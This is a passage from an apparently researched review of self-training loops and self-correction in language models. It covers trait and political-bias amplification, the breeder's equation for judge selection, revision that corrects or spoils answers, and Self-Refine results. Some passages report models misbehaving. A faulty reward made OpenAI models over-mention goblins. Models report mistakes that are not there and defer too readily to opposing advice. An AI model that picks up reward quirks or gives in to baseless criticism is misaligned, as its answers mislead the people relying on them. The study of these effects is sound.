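The first and last rows correspond to Roe and colleagues' restarted and continuing runs. Chen and colleagues proved that the collapse in the last row is general. If people's preferences form a consistent ranking and α = 1, the probability of the top answer approaches 1. If α is below 1, the other answers keep some probability, but their combined share approaches 0 as βλ / (1 − α) grows.

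This is extreme concentration, but it doesn't amplify the model's initial preference. Answer A started with a low probability and came to dominate because people liked it. The starting probabilities affect how long the collapse takes, but not which answer the model collapses to.

If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model may never settle. With three answers, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + a, an even split becomes unstable when

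α² + a²β²λ² / 3 > 1

Suppose each answer beats the next 80% of the time, so that a = 0.3, and all the compared answers come from the latest model. The model's preferences start to oscillate once β exceeds about 1.8 if α = 0.95, or once β exceeds 5 if α = 0.5. Chen and colleagues also proved that the loop always converges when α and βλ are small enough.

They checked these results on preferences constructed from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings of model responses. A larger α or βλ concentrated the probabilities in 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking, and increased the oscillations on average in 118 circular cases. These simulations used four answers per prompt and didn't train a language model, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real training reaches such extremes.

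### Predicting the change from the judge

In many self-training loops, a judge picks which of the model's own outputs to train on. This is what would happen if the drafts that Xu and colleagues' models scored highest became training data. Animal and plant breeders have long had a formula for selection of this kind, the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S

S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population, h² is the share of that difference the offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change. In a self-training loop, the candidate answers are the population, the answers the judge keeps are the parents, and the retrained model's answers are the offspring.

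S depends on how much the candidates vary and on whether the judge's preferences line up with the trait. It also depends on how strict the selection is, but for a judge that keeps two answers out of six this factor is about 0.95, if scores follow a bell curve. If training also copies the kept answers faithfully, so that h² = 1, the equation reduces to

change ≈ spread × agreement

where spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. Say a model answers questions about gambling, and three of its six candidates take the risky bet. The average is 0.5 and so is the spread. A judge with an agreement of 0.4 shifts the average by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the next model should take the risky bet 70% of the time. With an agreement of −0.4 it should do so 30% of the time. If all six candidates take the bet,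 the spread is zero and the judge can't change anything.

A five-week project in 2026 tested this rule on two small open models, Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, after fine-tuning them to favour risky gambles or to describe themselves as writers of insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and supervised fine-tuning on those two produced the next model. The product of spread and agreement accounted for about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. The rule predicted where a run would end using only measurements from the first round, with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.431, but that forecast is easy to beat when the values move so far. The rule's error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

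Two interventions, each tried once, worked as the equation predicts. In one run, the value had stopped changing because the candidate answers had become too similar. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the judge's choices could change the value again. In another run, the model's preference for risk had risen almost to the top of the scale. Replacing the judge with a rule that always picked the least risky answers lowered that preference.

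In the equation, the direction of change depends on the sign of the agreement, not on the initial strength of the preference. The claim that strong preferences grow and weak ones fade would therefore hold only if the agreement were positive for strong preferences and negative for weak ones. This would happen with a judge that shares the model's current preferences, like the critic in the essay example, whereas a judge with fixed preferences would push every model in the same direction. In practice, the agreement drifted during runs because the judge saw different candidates each time. In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, this drift was enough to make the preference grow in some runs and fade in others.

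### Political news

Two studies of news writing found steady amplification under supervised fine-tuning, where Roe and colleagues had mostly found none. The earlier study, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. It then had the model write its own version of each article by continuing the title and successive chunks of the real text, and trained the next model on these versions.

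Before fine-tuning, a classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. After training on the balanced set, the right-leaning share was 53.7%, and it peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation of training on synthetic text. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared. This looks like the claimed pattern, in which the strongest leaning grows and the weakest vanishes.

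The text also became incoherent. By the tenth generation, one article consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. The classifier was accurate on real articles, but its scores on near-gibberish aren't very informative. The rise up to the sixth generation is better evidence than the level afterwards, though the text was already deteriorating by then.

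GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling, so less likely phrasings dropped out of the training data at every step. That could explain only part of the growth, because the right-leaning share also grew when Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) sampled their training text at a temperature of 1 in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They also simulated feedback from users by lowering a disadvantaged group's share of prompts from 40% to 22% over three generations. This represents how a group that a model serves badly may stop using it and so contribute fewer prompts to the next round of training.

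The table gives the right-leaning share of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations before and after those three generations. The control used real articles instead of the model's own text, with the same changes in the mix of prompts.

| Training text | Continuing from the last model | Restarting from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 55.9% → 59.8% | 55.9% → 60.9% |
| The model's own text | 55.9% → 71.4% | 55.9% → 64.9% |

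The model's own text added about 12 percentage points when training continued and about 4 when it restarted. Restarting removed much of the effect, as it did with DPO, but here some of it remained. Changing the mix of simulated users had a smaller effect than the text. When Llama 2 7B trained on its own text, its right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 70.6% with the mix unchanged and to 74.0% with the mix changed. Quality declined in these loops too.

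Another comparison counts against the claim. When the first training set was more lopsided, Llama 2's right-leaning share started at 64.2% instead of 58.0%. Without simulated feedback, the share then rose by only 2.8 points, compared with 12.6 from the lower start, although it was still well below 100%.

Other tendencies shrank. On mathematics problems, the gap between the model's accuracy on easy and hard questions narrowed, mostly because the model got worse overall. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, which also fine-tuned models on natural language, reports that compositionality (building expressions from reusable parts) changed direction over the generations. A loop's effect on one trait therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

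Political leanings may have grown while the planted traits mostly didn't because the tendencies had different origins. GPT-2 leaned to the right or centre before anyone fine-tuned it, so anything that returned the model to its original behaviour would have strengthened that leaning. Roe and colleagues' original models showed little of most planted traits (hopelessness, for example, scored below 5 out of 100), so a return to original behaviour would have weakened those traits. If this is right, the decay of a planted trait doesn't show that a model's own preferences, which the claim is about, would also decay. One test would be to plant a trait that the original model already shows and vary how strongly it is planted.

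Adding outside text can change the result of a training loop. When Wang, Wu and colleagues mixed 10% of the real articles back into every round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% at the tenth generation, lower than at the start. In a separate run, the starting articles and the real articles mixed in later were all centrist. Mixing them in kept the text readable but reinforced the leaning, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

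The researchers concluded that growing bias and declining quality have different causes. They looked for neurons whose weights changed along with each. Of 9,216 neurons, they found 3,243 for bias and 1,033 for quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap fits separate causes. However, a correlation doesn't show that any of these neurons produces the bias.

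### Which loops amplify

Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran DPO on news articles, but they chose the preferred response in each pair only for its coherence. The text became more coherent, while the right-leaning share went from 63.1% to 61.3%, even when training continued from the latest model. Roe and colleagues' pairs consistently favoured the trait, and it grew. Both sets of experiments used DPO and carried weights forward. The models and traits differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the results are consistent with the breeder's equation, which predicts that selection won't push a trait in either direction if the judge's choices are unrelated to it.

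Imitation alone does not amplify a trait when the sample is large. In a simulation by Wang, Wu and colleagues, a curve hardly changes when it is repeatedly refitted to 100,000 points drawn from the previous curve. When they weight each point according to its probability under the current curve, the curve becomes narrower and taller with each generation and moves towards the original bias. This weighting is close to squaring the probabilities, which is what the critic with the writer's preferences did. With small samples, chance can strengthen or weaken a trait, which would explain why Roe and colleagues' supervised cases were so hard to reproduce.

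A loop therefore seems most likely to amplify a trait when something favours the trait in every cycle and the gains carry over to the next. The trait may be favoured by a judge, by the method used to build the training pairs, or perhaps by the original model's tendencies. The gains carry over through the weights, the training text, or an anchor that follows the latest model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward signal and training on model outputs together gave its models a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Mentions of goblins rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Some of the rewarded responses were then used for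 supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit and spread it to other personalities. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data.

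## When does a second look correct wrong answers, and when does it spoil right ones?

When a task has a single right answer, we can count how many wrong answers a round of self-refinement corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong, so nobody has to judge whether a rewrite is better. Self-refinement is called intrinsic self-correction when the model's weights stay fixed and all the feedback is its own.

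Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. One round then changes accuracy by

change = (1 − a) · r − a · d

Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (r = 0.2) and spoils 10% of right ones (d = 0.1). A model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 4 points, loses 8 and ends at 76%. A model that starts at 40% gains 12 points, loses 4 and ends at 48%. The same rates harm the first model and help the second because the first has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

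If the rates stay constant, more rounds bring both models towards the same accuracy:

r / (r + d) = 0.67

After three rounds, the first is at 71% and the second at 58%. A round helps a model that starts below this value and harms one that starts above it.

The new accuracy is r + (1 − r − d) · a, a straight line with slope 0.7 here. As in the telephone chains, a slope between 0 and 1 means convergence, not amplification. Real rates may not stay constant, because the errors that survive one round are probably harder. Different models also seldom share the same r and d.

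### With and without the answer key

Early tests of two self-correction methods, RCI and Reflexion, showed large gains, but the loops stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran such loops with and without this stopping rule. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

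| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, stopping at the right answer | One round, no answer key | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The stopping rule keeps the loop from revising right answers, so the damage rate is zero and accuracy can only rise, even if the revisions are guesses. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, replacing each wrong answer with a random pick from the untried options would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds, close to the 89.7% it actually reached. Huang and colleagues also object that anyone who already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model for them.

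Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all four rows. The prompt may have caused some of the drop, since it told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day will spend $75 on them in 30 days. When asked to find problems, it reported a mistake that wasn't there. The same prompt also led to real corrections. In a question about party bags, GPT-3.5 had allowed twice for guests who wouldn't turn up, and on review it corrected its answer from $18 to $24.

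More neutral prompts reduced the damage but didn't remove it. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K started at 62.0%. After one round, it fell to 43.5% with a prompt asking the model to report any serious problems, and to 58.0% with a prompt asking it to verify whether the answer was correct. After a second round, accuracy was 36.5% and 41.5%, respectively.

Self-correction also uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a related method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per problem, this method reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

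Their last objection is that, in one of the Self-Refine tasks, the first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to write sentences using all of the 20 to 30 words it was given. The feedback prompt then had the model identify the missing words. With these prompts, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first draft used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain had therefore come largely from telling the model to use all the words.

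Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied similar standards to research published up to May 2024. They argue that an experiment can show self-correction only if it starts from the best first answer the model can give with the same information. They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks with feedback obtained by prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time. They identify feedback as the bottleneck. Correction worked better with reliable feedback from outside the model or after large-scale training for self-correction.

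### When checking is easier than solving

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place. One possible reason is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the logic problem SAT, the solver must set each variable to true or false so as to satisfy every clause in a list, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

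Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this idea on five models and several tasks, including SAT, BBEH (difficult reasoning problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). They measured the shares of all questions whose answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing these by the shares that were initially wrong and initially right, respectively, gives the repair and damage rates below (r / d). The BBEH and exam columns cover multiple-choice questions only.

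| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.50 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.58 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.27 |

On SAT, Claude Haiku corrected about three-quarters of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones, so its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On BBEH, 26% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but its accuracy barely moved, from 35.0% to 34.5%. Given how often it corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones there, the two effects would cancel out at a starting accuracy of 34%, very close to its actual 35.0%.

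On the exam, accuracy could rise even when revision spoiled most of a model's right answers. Claude Haiku went from 11.0% to 13.5% although revision spoiled 77% of its right answers, because it had so few to lose. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when its first was right and 12% of the time when its first was wrong. This weak dependence is what one would expect if the model was mostly guessing both times. DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite made statistically significant gains of 6.5 and 7 points, but they also lost more than half of their right answers.

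The contrast between SAT and the other tasks fits the idea that easy checking keeps a model from spoiling right answers. But the procedures also differed. On SAT the model revised its first answer directly, whereas on BBEH and the exam it wrote a separate critique first. A critique that raises objections could lead the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

A comparison within BBEH avoids this problem. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how checkable each type of BBEH problem was and how much reasoning it needed. The average gain from revision rose with both ratings, but it correlated more strongly with checkability (a rank correlation of 0.65) than with reasoning (0.54). Problems that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, showed little gain or a loss. These results depend on how accurately the models rated the problems.

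Some tasks have no clear test of whether an answer needs changing. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue for a set of target words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so revision isn't always harmful in this game.

Stav and colleagues found that a second look can improve on a first answer. They didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as a majority vote, so their results don't show whether revision is the best use of that computation.

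### Do weaker models repair more of their errors?

Stronger models often gain less from revision. One simple reason, which follows from the identity, is that they have fewer errors to repair. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, argues that stronger models also repair a smaller share of their errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. He gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to verify and correct its wrong solutions.

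| Model | First accuracy | Errors repaired | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |

Li suggests that strong models make deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, while 77% of DeepSeek's were errors in logic or in understanding the problem. This is plausible, since a model that solves 94% of the problems fails only on the ones that are hardest for it. But the evidence for the paradox is weak. The confidence intervals overlap, and if DeepSeek had corrected three more errors, its rate would have matched GPT-3.5's.

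The repair rates of Stav and colleagues' models don't follow this pattern either. Gemini Pro had the highest first accuracy on every task in the table. It also had the highest repair rate on SAT and the second highest on BBEH, close behind Gemini Flash Lite. Its total gains were small because it began with few errors and, on BBEH, because it changed enough right answers to wrong ones to cancel most of its repairs.

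Li tested only wrong answers, so we can't tell from his figures how often revision spoils right ones, or which model would benefit from revising everything. This matters most for his result with several rounds of reflection, in which GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude 60.8%. Using the answer key to choose which answers to revise protects right answers in the same way as the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues criticised.

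His data also suggest that finding an error and fixing it are partly separate. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude labelled 10% as wrong and corrected 29%, so it must have corrected many solutions that it had labelled right when asked separately. It may have solved those problems again and done better, or some of the solutions may never have been wrong.

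### Answers that a program cannot read

To score thousands of outputs, researchers use a program that looks for the final answer in the text. If the model runs out of space before stating its answer, or writes it in an unexpected format, the program finds nothing and marks the output wrong. If the revision then gives the same answer in a readable form, the model appears to have corrected a mistake, although only the formatting changed. If the program can read the right answer in the first output but not in the revision, the model appears to have spoiled it.

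Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these effects with an exact sum:

total change = content + recovered − lost

Content is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, counting only cases in which both answers were readable. Recovered is the share in which an unreadable first answer became a readable right one. Lost is the share in which a readable right answer became unreadable. They applied this to 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 4 12B. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

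| Model and test | Total change | Content | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Nearly all of the large gains on the MMLU exam came from answers becoming readable. TriviaQA's factual questions were an exception, as the content of the answers improved slightly for both the 4B and 9B models. The two smallest models changed the content of their answers, mostly for the worse.

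Changing the prompts could even turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain. With the researchers' first prompts, outputs often hit the length limit during revision, and the 2B model appeared to lose 5.3 points on MMLU. After they fixed the prompts and allowed longer outputs, it appeared to gain 8.0 points.

An answer that becomes readable might also have changed, so the sum can't prove that the reasoning stayed the same. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the models' existing reasoning and made them add a final answer in a fixed format that the program was guaranteed to read. If unreadable answers explained everything, the total change would shrink to the content figure. Adding the final answer closed 55% to 85% of the gap between the two (median 71%) in the six cases where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable. On MMLU, gains of about 5 points remained for the 4B and 9B models.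 Some of that may be real correction, or the request for a final answer may have given the models another chance to think.

In a simpler test, the researchers took unreadable first outputs and added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" for the model to complete. On GSM8K, the 4B model then gave the right answer in 63.5% of cases, whereas two rounds of revision had recovered 19.2%.

These results cast the most doubt on earlier findings of changes of only a few points. With the first set of prompts, the 4B model lost 6.8 points on GSM8K, 6.5 of them because fewer of its answers were readable. GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% in Huang and colleagues' experiment is about the same size. GPT-3.5's fall from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA is much harder to explain this way, because about half of its right answers would have had to become unreadable.

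The SAT results need checking too. Easy verification should produce a high repair rate with almost no damage, but so can revision that makes unreadable answers readable, as in the MMLU rows. Stav and colleagues classify answers only as right or wrong, so their breakdown doesn't separate out unreadable ones. In Li's experiment, misread answers would explain how Claude could judge 90% of its supposedly wrong solutions to be right and still "correct" 29% of them. Neither possibility is established, but counting unreadable outputs before and after revision would settle most of the question.

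Chen and colleagues' finding is limited in scope because their main experiments used small models with extended reasoning switched off, and most of the larger models among them changed almost none of their readable answers. A model that changes more answers has more chances to correct wrong ones and to spoil right ones. The researchers also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and found total gains of 8 to 27.5 points with a content change of zero. But between 22% and 49% of these models' first answers were unreadable, so the tests are weak evidence of what the models would do with enough space to finish.

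### Revising only the doubtful answers

A loop doesn't have to revise everything. It could keep answers in which the model has high confidence and revise the rest. If it sends a share w of the wrong answers and a share k of the right ones for revision, the identity becomes

change = (1 − a) · w · r − a · k · d

Take the model that fell from 80% to 76%. If the loop revised 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones, accuracy would rise slightly, to 80.8%. To gain at all, this loop must be more than twice as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one. (This assumes that r and d are the same for the answers it selects as for the rest.)

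Chen and colleagues looked for cases in which a model's confidence, measured in several ways, could be used to choose which answers to revise. For the smallest models, confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers well enough. For the larger ones it sometimes did, but revision changed so few readable answers that even perfect selection could have gained at most about 3.6 points. The only promising case among 25 was the 9B model on TriviaQA. There, a selection rule fixed in advance and tested on new questions scored half a point higher than always revising or never revising, whichever was better.

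A published prompt called IoE tells a model to keep its answer if it is confident and otherwise update it. GPT-3.5 had improved with this prompt, but in a later test Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. This was partly because the prompt asks for the answer between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings.

### Holding on to a first answer, and giving it up

A second look can correct or spoil an answer only if the model changes it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied when this happens. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and came with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%.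 The prompt showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and hid it in the other half.

Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when they were hidden. When it could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed the answer. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this provided no new information.

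Kumaran and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the model just copies the answer it sees. When they replaced its answer to an easy question about even numbers with a wrong one, it rejected the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases. The source of the answer mattered more. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly found that six open-weight models had up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's made its confidence more accurate.

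Gemma also gave too much weight to opposition. By Bayes' rule, a model with confidence p in its answer should, after opposing advice from a source with accuracy q, have confidence

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

This falls below one half only if q is greater than p, so a model should switch only when the adviser's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

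| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which it should switch | Confidence below which it usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually changed its answer when an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice disagreed, unless its confidence was above 0.77, even though such advice is no better than chance. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice had about the right effect. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also kept its answers when they were visible, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

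Self-refinement involves both tendencies, because the model sees its draft and the feedback may oppose it. This would explain why the wording of a feedback prompt matters so much. If the feedback amounts to "everything looks good", as ChatGPT's usually did on school mathematics, the model keeps its answer, right or wrong. If the prompt requires the model to find problems, the model receives an objection even to a right answer and may give it too much weight. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, though, the opposition supposedly came from an outsider, and a model's own criticism might carry less weight.

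Their results also bear on whether revision amplifies a strong initial preference. Suppose 80% of a model's first answers to a question are A and 20% are B. If revision switches 10% of each to the other answer, the share of A falls to 74%. For A to gain, the model must switch away from B at more than four times the rate it switches away from A. If it switches 2% of A answers and 50% of B answers, the share of A rises to 88%. Gemma did change its less confident answers more often, and when given opposing advice, its rate of change dropped steeply once its confidence passed a threshold. Revision could therefore plausibly amplify a strong preference. But Kumaran and colleagues asked each question only once per condition, so they couldn't measure these shares.

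Without opposition, the model kept each visible answer, so the shares of A and B would also stay the same. But its confidence grew in whichever answer it had happened to give.

### Second thoughts inside a single answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and they spend much of it reviewing earlier steps. They can therefore correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one before anyone asks for a revision.

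Much of this reflection changes nothing. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines passages in which a model double-checks a step, usually a correct one, and then confirms it. Such passages often begin with "Wait". The model tended to give this word a lower probability when a confirmation followed than when something else did. The researchers therefore blocked "Wait" whenever its probability was below a threshold, without retraining the models. This shortened outputs by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with about the same accuracy.

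Liu and colleagues also noticed that in some outputs each confirmation made the opening words of the next one more probable, until the model was stuck in a loop. This amplifies the habit of checking within a single output, not a preference for one answer over another. They left these loops out of their statistics and didn't study them further.

Further reflection sometimes leads a model away from a right answer. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, call this answer drift, and identify it by comparing each answer a model commits to while reasoning with the correct one. In one competition problem, a small Nvidia reasoning model with 4 billion parameters correctly worked out that 2304 − 2025 = 279. It then questioned the result, reached 279 again by another approach, and decided that it still needed to verify it. It ran out of space before giving a final answer, so a scoring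 program would count this as a failure of mathematics even though the model had found the solution.

On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, that model's accuracy fell steadily as its outputs grew longer. Hard problems produce both long outputs and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that the extra reflection lowered accuracy. Lee and colleagues partly address this by comparing outputs of similar length. Among the shortest fifth, wrong outputs recalculated the same numbers about three times as often as right ones. But each group mixed different problems, so difficulty could still explain part of the difference. With 32 outputs for every problem, they could have run a better test by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

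They then rewarded the model for stretches of reasoning that led to a right intermediate answer and penalised it for those that led to a wrong one, to train it to treat the two kinds of reflection differently. Adding this to the stronger of two standard training methods raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

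## Does self-feedback improve writing and code?

An essay or a chat reply has no answer key, so someone has to compare the draft with the rewrite, and the result depends on who compares them. Code is easier to check because tests can show whether a program works, though not whether it is readable or secure.

### The original Self-Refine results

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models. Each pair of numbers gives the first draft's score, then the refined version's.

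| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Preference | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required words | Words used | 28.0 / 37.0 | 44.0 / 67.0 | 15.0 / 45.0 |
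| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 37.4 / 51.3 | 27.7 / 63.1 | 27.4 / 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Programs sped up | 14.8 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 27.3 / 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Right answers | 64.1 / 64.1 | 74.8 / 75.0 | 92.9 / 93.1 |

For the preference tasks, people compared some of the outputs without knowing which version was which. GPT-4 also compared outputs as a substitute for human judges, and Madaan and colleagues reported that its agreement with human judges ranged from 68% to 82%, depending on the task. GPT-4 also judged how well the code named its variables.

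The largest gains look bigger than they are. For dialogue, judges chose between the draft and the rewrite, so the two scores in each pair are shares of one vote, and each would be 50% if the judges had no preference. GPT-4's rewrites got 74.6%, a clear win, but the reported gain of 49.2 points is their lead over the drafts, which is twice their distance from an even split. The headline average of about 20 points combines leads like this with changes in accuracy.

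Self-feedback changed almost nothing on mathematics, where ChatGPT approved nearly every answer. It produced large gains on the task of including required words, but Huang and colleagues' later test with a clearer first prompt suggests that much of that improvement came from the instructions.

Madaan and colleagues also reported scores by round for three tasks, averaged over the models. The share of programs that the models sped up rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after the first round, then to 27.9% and 28.8%, so the first round produced nearly three-quarters of the gain. In the task of writing with required words, the score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. The gains in sentiment reversal were small and fairly even across rounds.

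### What does the criticism contribute?

Madaan and colleagues compared rewriting with no feedback, with generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with specific feedback. When ChatGPT optimised code, 23.9% of its first attempts were faster than the original program. Rewriting raised this to 24.8% with no feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback, so rewriting without feedback produced a quarter of the gain from specific feedback. For acronyms, generic feedback scored 54.0, closer to specific feedback (56.4) than to no feedback (48.0). Specific feedback mattered more in sentiment reversal, where it scored 43.2 and generic feedback scored 31.2.

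Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM using Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, left out the criticism. They gave a model a question and its own first response, with only the instruction "Please generate a better response". In another condition, they gave it the question and the same instruction without a first response. Other models compared the results with the original responses, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement.

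| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and first response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 70.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.2% | 95.2% |

Part of this improvement may come from longer responses. In one example, the question is a riddle about what runs around a yard without moving, and the first response is "A fence." The "better" response takes three sentences to give the same answer and explain it. A judge that favors fuller answers will prefer it, even though the short one was already correct.

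Ma and colleagues also measured how well a version of Llama 3 8B without instruction training predicted responses people had preferred. Adding the instruction lowered its prediction error slightly, from 2.283 to 2.262. The error was 2.275 when "another" replaced "better" in the instruction, and 2.284 when "worse" replaced it. The differences are tiny, but they suggest the model already associates "better" with a certain kind of response. Self-refinement could therefore push a text towards that kind of response whatever the criticism contains.

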